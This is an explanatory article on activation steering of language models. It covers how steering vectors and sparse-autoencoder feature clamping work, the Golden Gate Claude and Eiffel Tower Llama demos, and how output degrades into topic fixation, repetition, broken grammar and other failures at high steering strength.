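# How language models break when steered too hard: repetition, topic fixation and language drift

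## Activation steering and the ways it fails

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing its prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which shifts the text towards a subject, mood or habit, such as weddings or flattering the user. Researchers use the technique to test what a model's internal numbers represent, and some hope it will help make models safer. The best-known public demo was Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* in May 2024, a chatbot whose replies focused on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge.

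A small addition usually has no visible effect, and a moderate one changes the content but leaves the writing mostly intact. Past some point the writing itself breaks down, which is called over-steering. The model repeats a word over and over, writes ungrammatically, switches language, stops after a few words or answers a question the user didn't ask. The same few breakdowns occur across models and methods, which makes them useful clues to how a model handles internal states that ordinary text never produces.

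### How a model turns tokens into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 model in the earliest experiments described here, keeps " weddings" (with its leading space) as one token but splits "Weddings" into W, edd and ings. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. An activation is the list a model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, an activation has 1,600 numbers, which you can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length in a space of 1,600 dimensions.

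Layers do not overwrite the activation. They add to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Writing h for the activation and N for a normalisation step, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(N(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(N(h′))

The residual stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Anything a researcher adds at a middle layer remains a term in that sum after the last layer.

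Normalisation rescales an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Doubling every number in h leaves N(h) practically unchanged, so the layer receives the activation's direction but not its length. An oversized addition therefore shrinks the contribution of everything else in the sum to the next layer's input, without making that input larger overall.

After the last layer, the model normalises once more, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks the next token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, a small disturbance, such as one odd token, can build on itself.

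### Adding a vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic operation in one line:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space tied to some concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength, which multiplies v. A negative α steers the model away from the concept. Steering does not change the model's weights.

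Early methods searched for v by running gradient descent for each new vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found that subtraction was enough. They ran a model on the prompt "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When they paired "Love" with blank space instead of "Hate", the model still produced insults. Presumably a single activation encodes a lot besides the concept, and subtracting a well-matched opposite cancels much of it.

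One pair of prompts is still a noisy basis. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead (later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al.). Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter and averaged the differences:

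v = average over all pairs of (activation with the target answer − activation with the opposite answer)

A vector of this kind is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of texts. The best-known method for computing one is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). The two sets of texts don't have to come in pairs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 texts showing a trait such as "evil" or "joy", and contrasted them with either 500 texts showing the opposite or 500 that the model produced from an empty prompt.

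### Sparse-autoencoder features and clamping

A sparse autoencoder can find directions without the researcher choosing a concept beforehand, which a difference of means requires. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, with a penalty for using many of them at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. People or other models then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. The decomposition is incomplete, with the features accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

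A feature has a direction, so it can serve as v in the formula above. Templeton and colleagues did something slightly different, which they call clamping. They split the activation into the part that the autoencoder rebuilds and the part that it misses, set one feature to a chosen value c, left the missed part alone and put the two back together. If the feature's value was f and its direction is d (taken here to have length 1), the arithmetic comes to:

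h ← h + (c − f)d

Clamping is also an addition, but the amount added varies from token to token. If a feature's activation is already 4, adding 10 raises it to 14, while clamping it at 10 adds only 6. If the activation is 0, both raise it to 10. In one Llama experiment, clamping brought a concept into the output more reliably than adding did.

Templeton and colleagues measure the clamped value in multiples of the feature's highest value on their training texts. They usually had to exceed that maximum to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, so one feature raised alone has to make up for the others. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses "clamping" more loosely to mean keeping the activation's component along v within a range, which limits the push without fixing its size.

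### Which tokens get the push

The formula doesn't specify which token positions to steer, and researchers have chosen different ones. Turner and colleagues added their vector only at the front of the prompt, over as many tokens as their contrast prompts had. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, including generated tokens. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every position of every input.

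The choice of which token positions to steer affects how output breaks. Turner and colleagues found that steering was stronger at later positions, but that changing the last position of the prompt reliably broke the syntax. They guessed that attention then cannot blend the vector with the rest of the context. Steering every generated token is a still heavier intervention, because the vector is applied again at each token to a model already reading text that the vector has shaped.

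Eshraghi and colleagues tested how many tokens need steering by choosing at random, with a set probability, whether to steer each one. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering all of them. For emotions, it took about 70% of tokens to get three quarters of the effect. On Gemma-2 2B, a smaller Google model, both repetition and a standard measure of disfluency rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. However, these runs used safeguards that shrank the activation back to its original length after each addition, kept it within a range along v, and discouraged repeated tokens. Without the safeguards, the disfluency score on a Gemma subset was about 82 instead of 30, and repetition was roughly three times as high. The team only switched the safeguards on and off together, so this comparison can't show how much each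 one helped.

### How hard is the push?

A bare value of α means little. In the same experiments, with a steering vector of length 1 in every case, the best strengths were between 2 and 2.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 30 and 35 on Gemma-2 2B. The number to compare is the relative push, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original activation:

relative push = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Adding a steering vector of length 1 at strength 7.5 to an activation of length 15 gives a relative push of 7.5 / 15 = 0.5.

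If v is at right angles to h, a relative push of 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and normalisation then scales the original part down to 89% of its former length. A relative push of 10 turns the activation by 84 degrees and leaves the original part at about a tenth of its former length. The original part keeps shrinking as the push grows, which is roughly why very large strengths erase the prompt.

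Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with an anger vector about as long as the activations they added it to. They used it at strength 10, so the addition was nearly ten times as long as the original activations. The model still produced readable, very angry English. But they added the vector at only two positions at the front of the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a strength of 10 is safe in general. Steering at every token leaves the model no undisturbed position to draw on.

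A vector's direction also affects how much it disrupts the output. When Turner and colleagues added random vectors as long as the anger vector at strength 10, the output shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before. A vector made from keyboard mashing disrupted generation when it was about as long as the anger vector at strength 1, and at strength 1,000 GPT-2-XL's output no longer followed English syntax.

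Ordinary text produces activations in only part of the available space, which is the model's usual range. Activations outside it are off-distribution. The relative push roughly indicates how far steering has moved an activation, but not whether the activation has left the usual range, because that also depends on the direction of the push. A modest push in an unusual direction may move an activation out of the range, while a larger push along a well-used direction may not.

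### Measuring the damage

The repeated n-gram rate detects loops by measuring how many runs of n consecutive words or tokens repeat earlier ones. The sentence "I am the tower and I am the tower and I am the tower" has 14 words and therefore 12 runs of three, but only five are distinct: "I am the", "am the tower", "the tower and", "tower and I" and "and I am". The other seven are repeats, so the rate is 7/12, or 0.58. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to rebuild Anthropic's demo on an open model, treats a rate above about 0.2 as a sign of trouble in short answers. Another definition counts every run that occurs more than once, including its first appearance, which gives 12/12 for the same sentence. Decoding settings also affect the rate. Turner and colleagues generated text with a penalty on tokens already used, which would suppress some loops.

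Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while one token at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits. Very low entropy over many steps suggests the model is stuck repeating itself, and very high entropy suggests it is picking tokens almost at random.

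Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is the average of −log₂ p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the cross-entropy is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, here 2² = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

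Papers use these numbers in two ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran steered models over a million tokens of ordinary web text to measure how much steering harms prediction in general. Eshraghi and colleagues had an unsteered GPT-2 score the steered model's output to test whether it resembles normal prose. The second method can miss repetition, because a loop is easy to predict once it has begun and may score fairly well. It therefore makes sense to report repetition alongside perplexity, as Eshraghi and colleagues did.

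These numbers don't measure whether a fluent answer addresses the question, so researchers ask another language model to judge that. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly an answer showed the steered behaviour, from 1 to 10. Louapre follows AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, and gives separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the marks, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Marks of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any mark is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent reply that ignores the concept scores the same as gibberish about it.

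### The failure patterns

The early papers treated breakdown mostly as a limit to stay under. Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at larger multipliers, so they narrowed their range. Templeton and colleagues mention that clamping a feature at about 100 times its observed maximum typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Seven patterns recur in later experiments, which focus on the broken output itself.

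The seven types of failure overlap. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with a wedding vector at strength 100 and got text that was no longer grammatical but still about a wedding. Topic fixation is the mildest type because the sentences stay fluent, and whether it counts as damage depends on what the user asked for. The two quoted samples in the table are steered outputs from Turner and colleagues' wedding experiments, and the others are invented to illustrate each type.

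| Pattern | What happens | Sample | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic fixation | Fluent text returns to the steered concept whatever the prompt | "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season." (quoted) | Judge's marks for concept and instruction |
| Broken grammar | Words stop forming sentences | "I don't know what i n the being of it." (quoted) | Perplexity, judge's mark for fluency |
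| Repetition collapse | A token, word or phrase repeats | "The tower the tower the tower the tower the" (invented) | Repeated n-gram rate, low token entropy |
| Truncation collapse | The output ends far too early or is nearly empty | "To bake bread, you" (invented, complete output) | Output length |
| Language drift | The language or script changes unasked | "The bridge opened in spring et relie les deux rives." (invented) | Language-detection software |
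| Refusal | The model declines a harmless request | "I'm sorry, I can't help with pancake recipes." (invented) | Judge's mark for instruction |
| Off-topic answer | A fluent reply answers some other question | "First loosen the wheel nuts," when asked for the capital of Peru (invented) | Judge's mark for instruction |

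## Golden Gate Claude: a fluent model that keeps returning to one subject

On 23 May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its public chat site, where anyone could open it by clicking a bridge logo. Two days earlier the company had published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes the feature used to steer the model. The feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team found it with an autoencoder trained only on text. Anthropic took the demo offline after 24 hours.

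Turner and colleagues had already steered GPT-2-XL to bring up weddings, so steering a model towards a subject was not new. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected reactions from that week in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, including one from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who thought much of the hype came from people who had never come across steering. But he also said that Sonnet was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer.

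In their paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at 10 times its observed maximum, on both the user's question and the reply. The feature's unclamped value lies between zero and that maximum, so the clamp adds 9 to 10 times the maximum, which is nearly the same amount whatever the text is about. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the multiple for the public version, which may have been different.

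### What the replies kept and lost

Anthropic described three typical replies from the demo. In one, a user asked how to spend $10, and the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. This answers the question, but it is a strange recommendation for someone who may live far from San Francisco.

When a user asked Golden Gate Claude for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. This reply is fine on its own, since the user didn't choose a subject. The fault is only noticeable when the next replies are about the bridge too.

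The third reply was about the model itself: when asked what it imagined it looked like, it would usually describe the bridge. In a similar test published with the paper, Anthropic asked the model, "what is your physical form?" Without steering, it answered that it had none because it was an AI model, but with steering it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", which is grammatical and addresses the question directly but is false.

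The public version did not always make this mistake. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a transcript posted by the user riceissa (2024), the model says that it is Claude, that Anthropic made it and that it has no physical form, then adds that it is "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. The transcript doesn't show why it answered correctly. The public version may have run at a lower multiple, or the model may have a better-rehearsed answer to "who are you?" than to a question about physical form.

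Telling the model to avoid the subject helped little. The user proposed a game in which the model must not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model broke the rule while agreeing to it, by mentioning "the iconic San Francisco bridge". It admitted losing and promised to be more careful, but broke the rule again several times. It could restate the rule and recognise a violation when the user pointed one out, but it couldn't follow the rule. This isn't a clean test, because the rule itself mentioned the bridge. However, the model had already brought up the bridge at the start of the conversation, when it welcomed the user there in response to a plain greeting at most.

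The damage was more visible on a harder task. The software developer Simon Willison asked the demo for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply has a title, a list of ingredients with quantities, numbered steps and a cheerful last line. But the recipe is unusable, because the ingredients include "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, and one step is to lay a length of the bridge out flat. The reply also contains a non-word, "divtain", where the sentence seems to need "maintain", so the language had started to break down too.

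Mowshowitz quotes a user who complained that the demo was "actually misreading questions" as well as changing the subject, and who wished for a slider to turn the clamp down. Templeton and colleagues had tried weaker settings on other features. With a transit-infrastructure feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model still answered a question about how to reach a nearby grocery store, but it advised walking across a bridge instead of just walking.

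### Why a constant push keeps returning to the subject

In ordinary text, the bridge feature generally becomes active when the bridge comes up and falls back when the text moves on. A single push towards the bridge could in principle work the same way, producing one mention before the model continues with its answer. Clamping stops the feature from falling back, so every token, including "the" and "pretzel", carries the same large bridge component at the middle layer.

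Later layers then have to turn that component into words about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested the overall effect by running prompts that don't normally activate the feature, with and without the clamp. They did not trace how the change passed from the middle layer to the output.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment on smaller models that gives some idea of how steering affects a model's output. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers between had computed. If those layers had already converted the vector into some other internal signal, the steering effect should have survived. In all 14 cases across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network (around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in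 Llama). The effect therefore still depended on the added vector through most of the network. The experiment used word tasks and did not test topic fixation, so applying the result to Claude is an inference.

The clamp also acts on the question, which may explain the misreadings. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for addition while the model read a short program that multiplies two numbers. The model gave the sum as the answer and explained that the program adds. Since the clamp covered both the program and the reply, the experiment can't show whether the error arose in reading the program or in writing the answer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports results that suggest the prompt is the more likely source. The team could use strengths of up to 50 on a Gemma model and 80 on a Llama model when they steered only generated tokens,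 but at most 5 when they steered every prompt token and 3 when they steered everything. They used difference-of-means vectors, so the numbers don't apply directly to clamped features, but steering the prompt seems to be much more disruptive than steering the reply.

Feedback may also have contributed to the fixation, since every "bridge" the model writes becomes input for later tokens, but Anthropic didn't measure its effect. The clamp fixes the bridge feature's value, so, contrary to one popular explanation, repeated mentions can't raise it further at the clamped layer. Any effect that grows with repetition must come through other features, such as those for San Francisco or fog, or through attention in the layers after the clamp. The fog and seawater in the pretzel recipe are consistent with such an effect, but also with a push that favours everything related to the bridge.

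Evidence from other models suggests that context matters. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers kept steering a model off its subject but placed some on-topic text in its context. This raised the score of what followed by 21.8 points, about half the improvement seen when models corrected themselves partway through a reply. By the same reasoning, text about the bridge in Golden Gate Claude's context should help keep it on that subject, though the researchers did not test this directly.

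Another test is to stop steering early and see whether the effect lasts. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested four models on five tasks, steering only a short span that began at the last token of the prompt. Steering even a single token often kept much of the effect, and did less harm to the model's general abilities than steering throughout. In some tasks the behaviour appeared only in the format of the final answer, which came after a stretch of reasoning and long after the steering had stopped. This doesn't show that the generated text alone sustains the effect, because later tokens can also attend to the steered token's altered activations. But the results suggest that a lasting effect doesn't require steering every token, at least for the behaviours they studied.

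### Twenty-nine other features

The demo showed one feature at one setting. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, tested 29 features of the same model, mostly related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply beyond that range.

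The shared range surprised the team. Templeton and colleagues had found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varies by feature, so one might have expected the damage to vary too. But the team tested only nine settings, so features with somewhat different limits would look alike. It also estimated accuracy from only ten samples per question.

Durmus and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for the details of their method, so their strengths are presumably also multiples of a feature's maximum. If so, the model that claimed to be the bridge was running at twice the upper limit. It still wrote fluent sentences, so a model can evidently lose much of its accuracy while its grammar stays intact. A reader who judged the demo by its prose alone would have underestimated the damage.

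The appendix by Durmus and colleagues shows how responses to one prompt decline as steering gets stronger. The prompt asks the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", and the steered feature is "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offers several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At strength 5, it gives one completion ("she answered politely"), then comments that "she" is a common convention because nursing has historically been mostly female, though there are also many male nurses. At strength 12, it doesn't complete the sentence. It greets the user and talks about the shortage of men in elementary teaching, ending with "in't we?"

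This is the same pattern as with the bridge, but with a theme instead of an object. By strength 12, the reply no longer mentions the nurse but is still about gender in the workplace. As the strength increases, at first the reply wanders only after doing the task. At higher strength it no longer does the task, and its language starts to break down at about the same point. This evidence comes from one prompt and one feature, and the appendix shows no strength between 5 and 12. Louapre's rebuild of the demo on an open model covers intermediate strengths in much finer steps.

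### What the feature means at ten times its maximum

Anthropic took the change in behaviour as confirmation that its features are likely a faithful part of how the model represents the world, and do more than correlate with concepts in the input. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) disputes that the demo justifies the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature".

The objection uses Anthropic's own data. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were almost all on passages about the bridge. Weaker ones were on passages about other landmarks and similar bridges, and many had no visible connection to it. Because weak activations are far more common than strong ones, the median activation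 falls under "irrelevant". The post estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough to justify the feature's name.

A commenter replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, since removing small ones harms the model's predictions less. In an invented example, a feature is active on 10 tokens about the bridge, at 0.8 of its maximum, and on 90 tokens about other things, at 0.05. The bridge's share is 10% if all activations count equally, but 8 / (8 + 4.5), or 64%, if they are weighted by size. Templeton and colleagues make a similar argument, and suspect that very weak activations mean little.

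Which count is right depends on how you use the feature. For steering, only the strongest activations matter, and the label fits those well. The weak activations are a serious problem for an alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" feature becomes active, because most alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. This distinction comes from the post, and it seems the fairest way to read the dispute.

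Golden Gate Claude was steered with this direction at a value far above its normal maximum. The fixation is good evidence that later layers of Sonnet respond to a very large amount of the direction by producing text about the bridge, but it doesn't show what the direction contributes at a twentieth of its maximum, which is closer to its level on most of the tokens where it is normally active. Durmus and colleagues warn that adding a constant may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

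A feature also does not have to produce the thing it responds to. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "primary". Strong steering with it made a model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary" and the model was predicting the next one. The output alone would wrongly suggest that the feature responds to "school". The bias and politics features had side effects even within the safe range. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by about 4%.

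The bridge feature was thus a fortunate case, because the input that activates it and the output it produces are about the same subject. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They could steer the model with features, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also point out that researchers use steering both to control models and to check whether a feature's label is correct. The check is weak if a researcher adjusts the strength until the output matches the label.

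A better check would be to clamp the bridge feature at the modest values it usually takes and look for an effect. But Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond the observed maximum to get interesting results, so clamping at those modest values may not visibly change the text.

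## The Eiffel Tower Llama: how output changes as strength rises

The public could chat with Golden Gate Claude for a day but couldn't change its settings. In November 2025 Louapre, who works at the open-model company Hugging Face, published an attempt to build a similar chatbot from publicly available components, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Full access to the model made it possible to raise the steering strength in small steps and see where the output began to break down.

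The feature came from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up autoencoder features and steering open models with them. Eiffel Tower features turned up in every layer the autoencoders covered, from 3 to 27, but layer 15, near the middle, had only one clear candidate, feature 21576. Its highest recorded activation is 4.77. It is normally active on about one token in 14,000, but steering adds it to every token. Llama splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, E, iff and el, and the feature's strongest activations listed on Neuronpedia are all on "el", when the model has read the whole name.

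Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature's direction favours when applied directly to the output scores. For this feature they include " lump", " stalk" and " Vintage", each with a tiny boost of 0.07 and none related to Paris. So the direction doesn't directly favour words about the tower, and any such words must come from how later layers process it.

### Three ranges of strength

Louapre added the direction, scaled to length 1, at every token of the prompt and the reply, with strengths from 0 to about 14. At each strength, the model answered 50 of the roughly 800 instructions in Alpaca Eval, a public set, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. GPT-OSS, an open model, gave each answer up to 2 marks each for concept, instruction and fluency. Louapre also measured the repeated 3-gram rate, searched for the word "eiffel", and computed the cross-entropy of the answer under the unsteered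 model, which he calls surprise.

Up to a strength of about 5, hardly anything changed. The concept mark stayed at zero, fluency and instruction following stayed close to 2, surprise was at its unsteered level and repetition was minimal.

At steering strengths between 5 and 10, the Eiffel Tower began to appear in the output. The concept score, surprise and repetition all rose, while fluency and instruction following fell abruptly at a threshold of about 7 to 9. Activations at layer 15 have a typical length of about 15, so the threshold is roughly half that length.

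Above a strength of 10, the model again stopped mentioning the tower. Fluency and instruction following dropped towards zero, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The concept mark fell too, despite the stronger steering. "E" is the first piece of "Eiffel", so the model was presumably starting the name over and over without reaching the next piece, "iff". Neither a judge nor a search for "eiffel" would detect the tower in such strings.

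The damage more likely comes from the way later layers respond to the added vector, or from small errors that build up as the model reads its own output, than from the vector overwhelming the rest of the activation. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a strength of 8.5 leaves the original part at 87% of its former length after normalisation, and a strength of 14 leaves it at 73%. Shrinking the original part by about a quarter doesn't seem enough to reduce the model's output to one letter.

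Louapre picked the best strength using the harmonic mean of the three marks, because a plain average would favor the unsteered model. A model that never mentions the tower gets roughly 0, 2 and 2, which gives an average of 1.33, higher than any steered version, but a harmonic mean of zero. The harmonic mean was highest at a strength of 8.5, where the average marks were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. This optimum is approximate because the curve was very noisy. With 50 answers per setting, scores at two strengths have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

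### Broken grammar

In the middle range, the model still writes about the tower, but poorly. Louapre mentions awkward phrasing at the best setting and found that the model sometimes misspelled "Eiffel". The judge accepted the misspelled name as a reference to the tower, but the word search missed it. This is one reason the two concept measures correlated only loosely (0.45). The model could also refer to the tower without naming it, for example as a large metal structure in Paris.

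The misspellings may occur because the model has to choose three particular tokens in a row to write "Eiffel". If steering reduced the chance of getting each token right to 90%, the whole name would come out right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. The same kind of error may explain "divtain" in Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe. Grammar is fragile in a similar way, because a sentence often needs one particular short word at a particular point, and a single wrong choice makes the sentence ungrammatical.

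A subject or mood is more robust because many different words can convey it. GPT-2-XL was still writing about a wedding after its sentences had become incoherent. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) measured this in an experiment that used features to make small models' text more positive. The last two columns give the share of words and of three-word runs that are distinct.

| Strength | Positive outputs from negative prompts | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct three-word runs |
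|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 27 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 34 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 86 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 126 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Steering had nearly reached its target by a strength of 0.6. Raising the strength to 2.1 added less than one percentage point of positivity but almost quadrupled perplexity. The share of distinct three-word sequences barely changed, so repeated phrases can't explain the rise in perplexity. The vocabulary narrowed and the wording became less natural, so grammar can break down without repetition collapse.

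Across the sweep in the Eiffel experiment, repetition had a correlation of −0.90 with both fluency and instruction following. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the low marks, because rising strength could have produced both. Repetition had zero correlation with the concept mark because the mark rose with repetition at first, then fell as repetition got worse, and the two trends cancelled out.

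### The threshold moves with the prompt

Before the sweep, Louapre tried the feature by hand on Neuronpedia with two prompts:

| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

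A strength of 8 works for the first prompt but is too weak for the second. Raising it to 11 fixes the second but ruins the answer to the first. These are single examples, and another run might have turned out differently. But the larger sweep also found that, at any given strength, some prompts gave good answers and others failed completely.

Louapre doesn't explain why the model tolerates more steering on the business prompt. One untested possibility is that a request for business ideas leads the model into a familiar format, a numbered list under headings, which keeps the answer going and limits where the tower can appear. "Who are you?" asks for one short statement, and the feature may supply a competing answer to that question.

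The right strength also varies between features. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* applied the same strength to many features of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and found that it produced gibberish for some features and was too weak for others. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 for a coffee feature, 10 for one about sadness and 15 for one about phrases like "would have". Their coefficients are on a different scale from Louapre's, so only the spread is informative.

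The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Ronge and colleagues saw chaotic output when they steered early layers and little effect when they steered late ones. Part of the reason may be that activations grow with depth. Louapre found that their typical length in Llama is roughly equal to the layer number, so a steering vector of length 8.5 would be nearly three times as long as the activation at layer 3, but only about a third as long at layer 27. Steering a late layer also leaves fewer layers in which the model can turn the change into words.

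### The best setting still failed on most prompts

Louapre then tested the steered model at strength 8.5 on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens, and compared it with an unsteered Llama that was simply told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model's average harmonic mean was 0.44 out of 2, compared with 1.67 for the instructed model, and its fluency score was 0.78, compared with 1.55. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept and 1.35 for the instruction. Its repetition rate was 0.27, above the warning level of 0.2.

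Most answers scored zero on at least one measure, which these averages don't show. If every answer had scored 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, the harmonic mean would have been 1.0, but it was 0.44 because many answers got a zero. A single answer's harmonic mean is zero if any of its marks is zero, and otherwise at least 1, because the lowest nonzero mark is 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at most 44% of answers avoided a zero, and at least 56% left out the tower, ignored the instruction or were unreadable.

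Elsewhere, Louapre says that about 20% of prompts have a zero. That figure can't refer to this setting and presumably describes a later, improved version.

The concept mark was higher and fluency lower than in the 50-prompt sweep. This may be chance, since the prompts were different, but the longer limit would also shift both in these directions. A 512-token answer has more room to mention the tower and to fall into a loop.

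### Penalising repetition

Louapre tried several remedies, each of which also tests a possible explanation for what goes wrong. The most successful was to penalize repeated tokens and make sampling less random.

A repetition penalty lowers the score that a model gives to a possible next token if that token has already appeared. With a penalty of 1.1, the software divides a positive score by 1.1 and multiplies a negative score by 1.1. Suppose " tower" scores 22 and its nearest rival scores 21. Without the penalty, " tower" is about 2.7 times as likely as the rival. Once " tower" has appeared, its score drops to 20, and the rival becomes about 2.7 times as likely as " tower". The penalty doesn't grow with further repeats, so a token with a large enough lead can remain the most likely however often it has appeared.

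At the same time, Louapre lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so halving the temperature doubles the gaps between scores and makes unlikely tokens rarer. The two changes reduced repetition and clearly improved fluency, without making the tower appear less often.

The improvement in fluency suggests that at a strength of 8.5 the model often still ranks a sensible continuation just below the token that would continue the loop. If the model had lost the ability to form sentences, blocking loops should have produced gibberish without repeats, and fluency would have stayed low. This supports the idea that repetition itself causes much of the damage at this strength. The evidence doesn't cover the "E E E" range, because Louapre tested the penalty only at 8.5.

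We also can't tell which change helped more. The penalty acts directly on loops. A lower temperature should mainly prevent odd choices, such as a wrong piece in the middle of a name, and on its own it often makes loops more likely. So the penalty probably caused the drop in repetition, but either change could have improved fluency.

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, left the penalty out because it often doesn't match normal use of models. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but repetition rates from experiments with and without a penalty aren't comparable.

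### Clamping and the suppressor hypothesis

Louapre also tried clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 to it. The tower appeared in more answers, and none of the other measures got worse.

One possible explanation for clamping's advantage is that adding can overshoot. When the model has just written "Eiffel", the feature is already active, perhaps near its maximum of 4.77. Adding 8.5 would raise it to about 13.3, in the range where the sweep produced gibberish, while clamping holds it at 8.5. But if overshooting were the reason, clamping should have made the answers more fluent, and it improved the concept score instead.

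The other reason is that steering may activate features that weaken the tower feature, much as negative feedback regulates a signal in a living cell. Louapre calls these features suppressors. A reply such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not" would be a sign of them. Clamping would keep the tower feature at its set level despite the suppressors, which would explain why the tower appeared more often without any change in fluency. Louapre didn't look for suppressors and presents the idea as a hypothesis.

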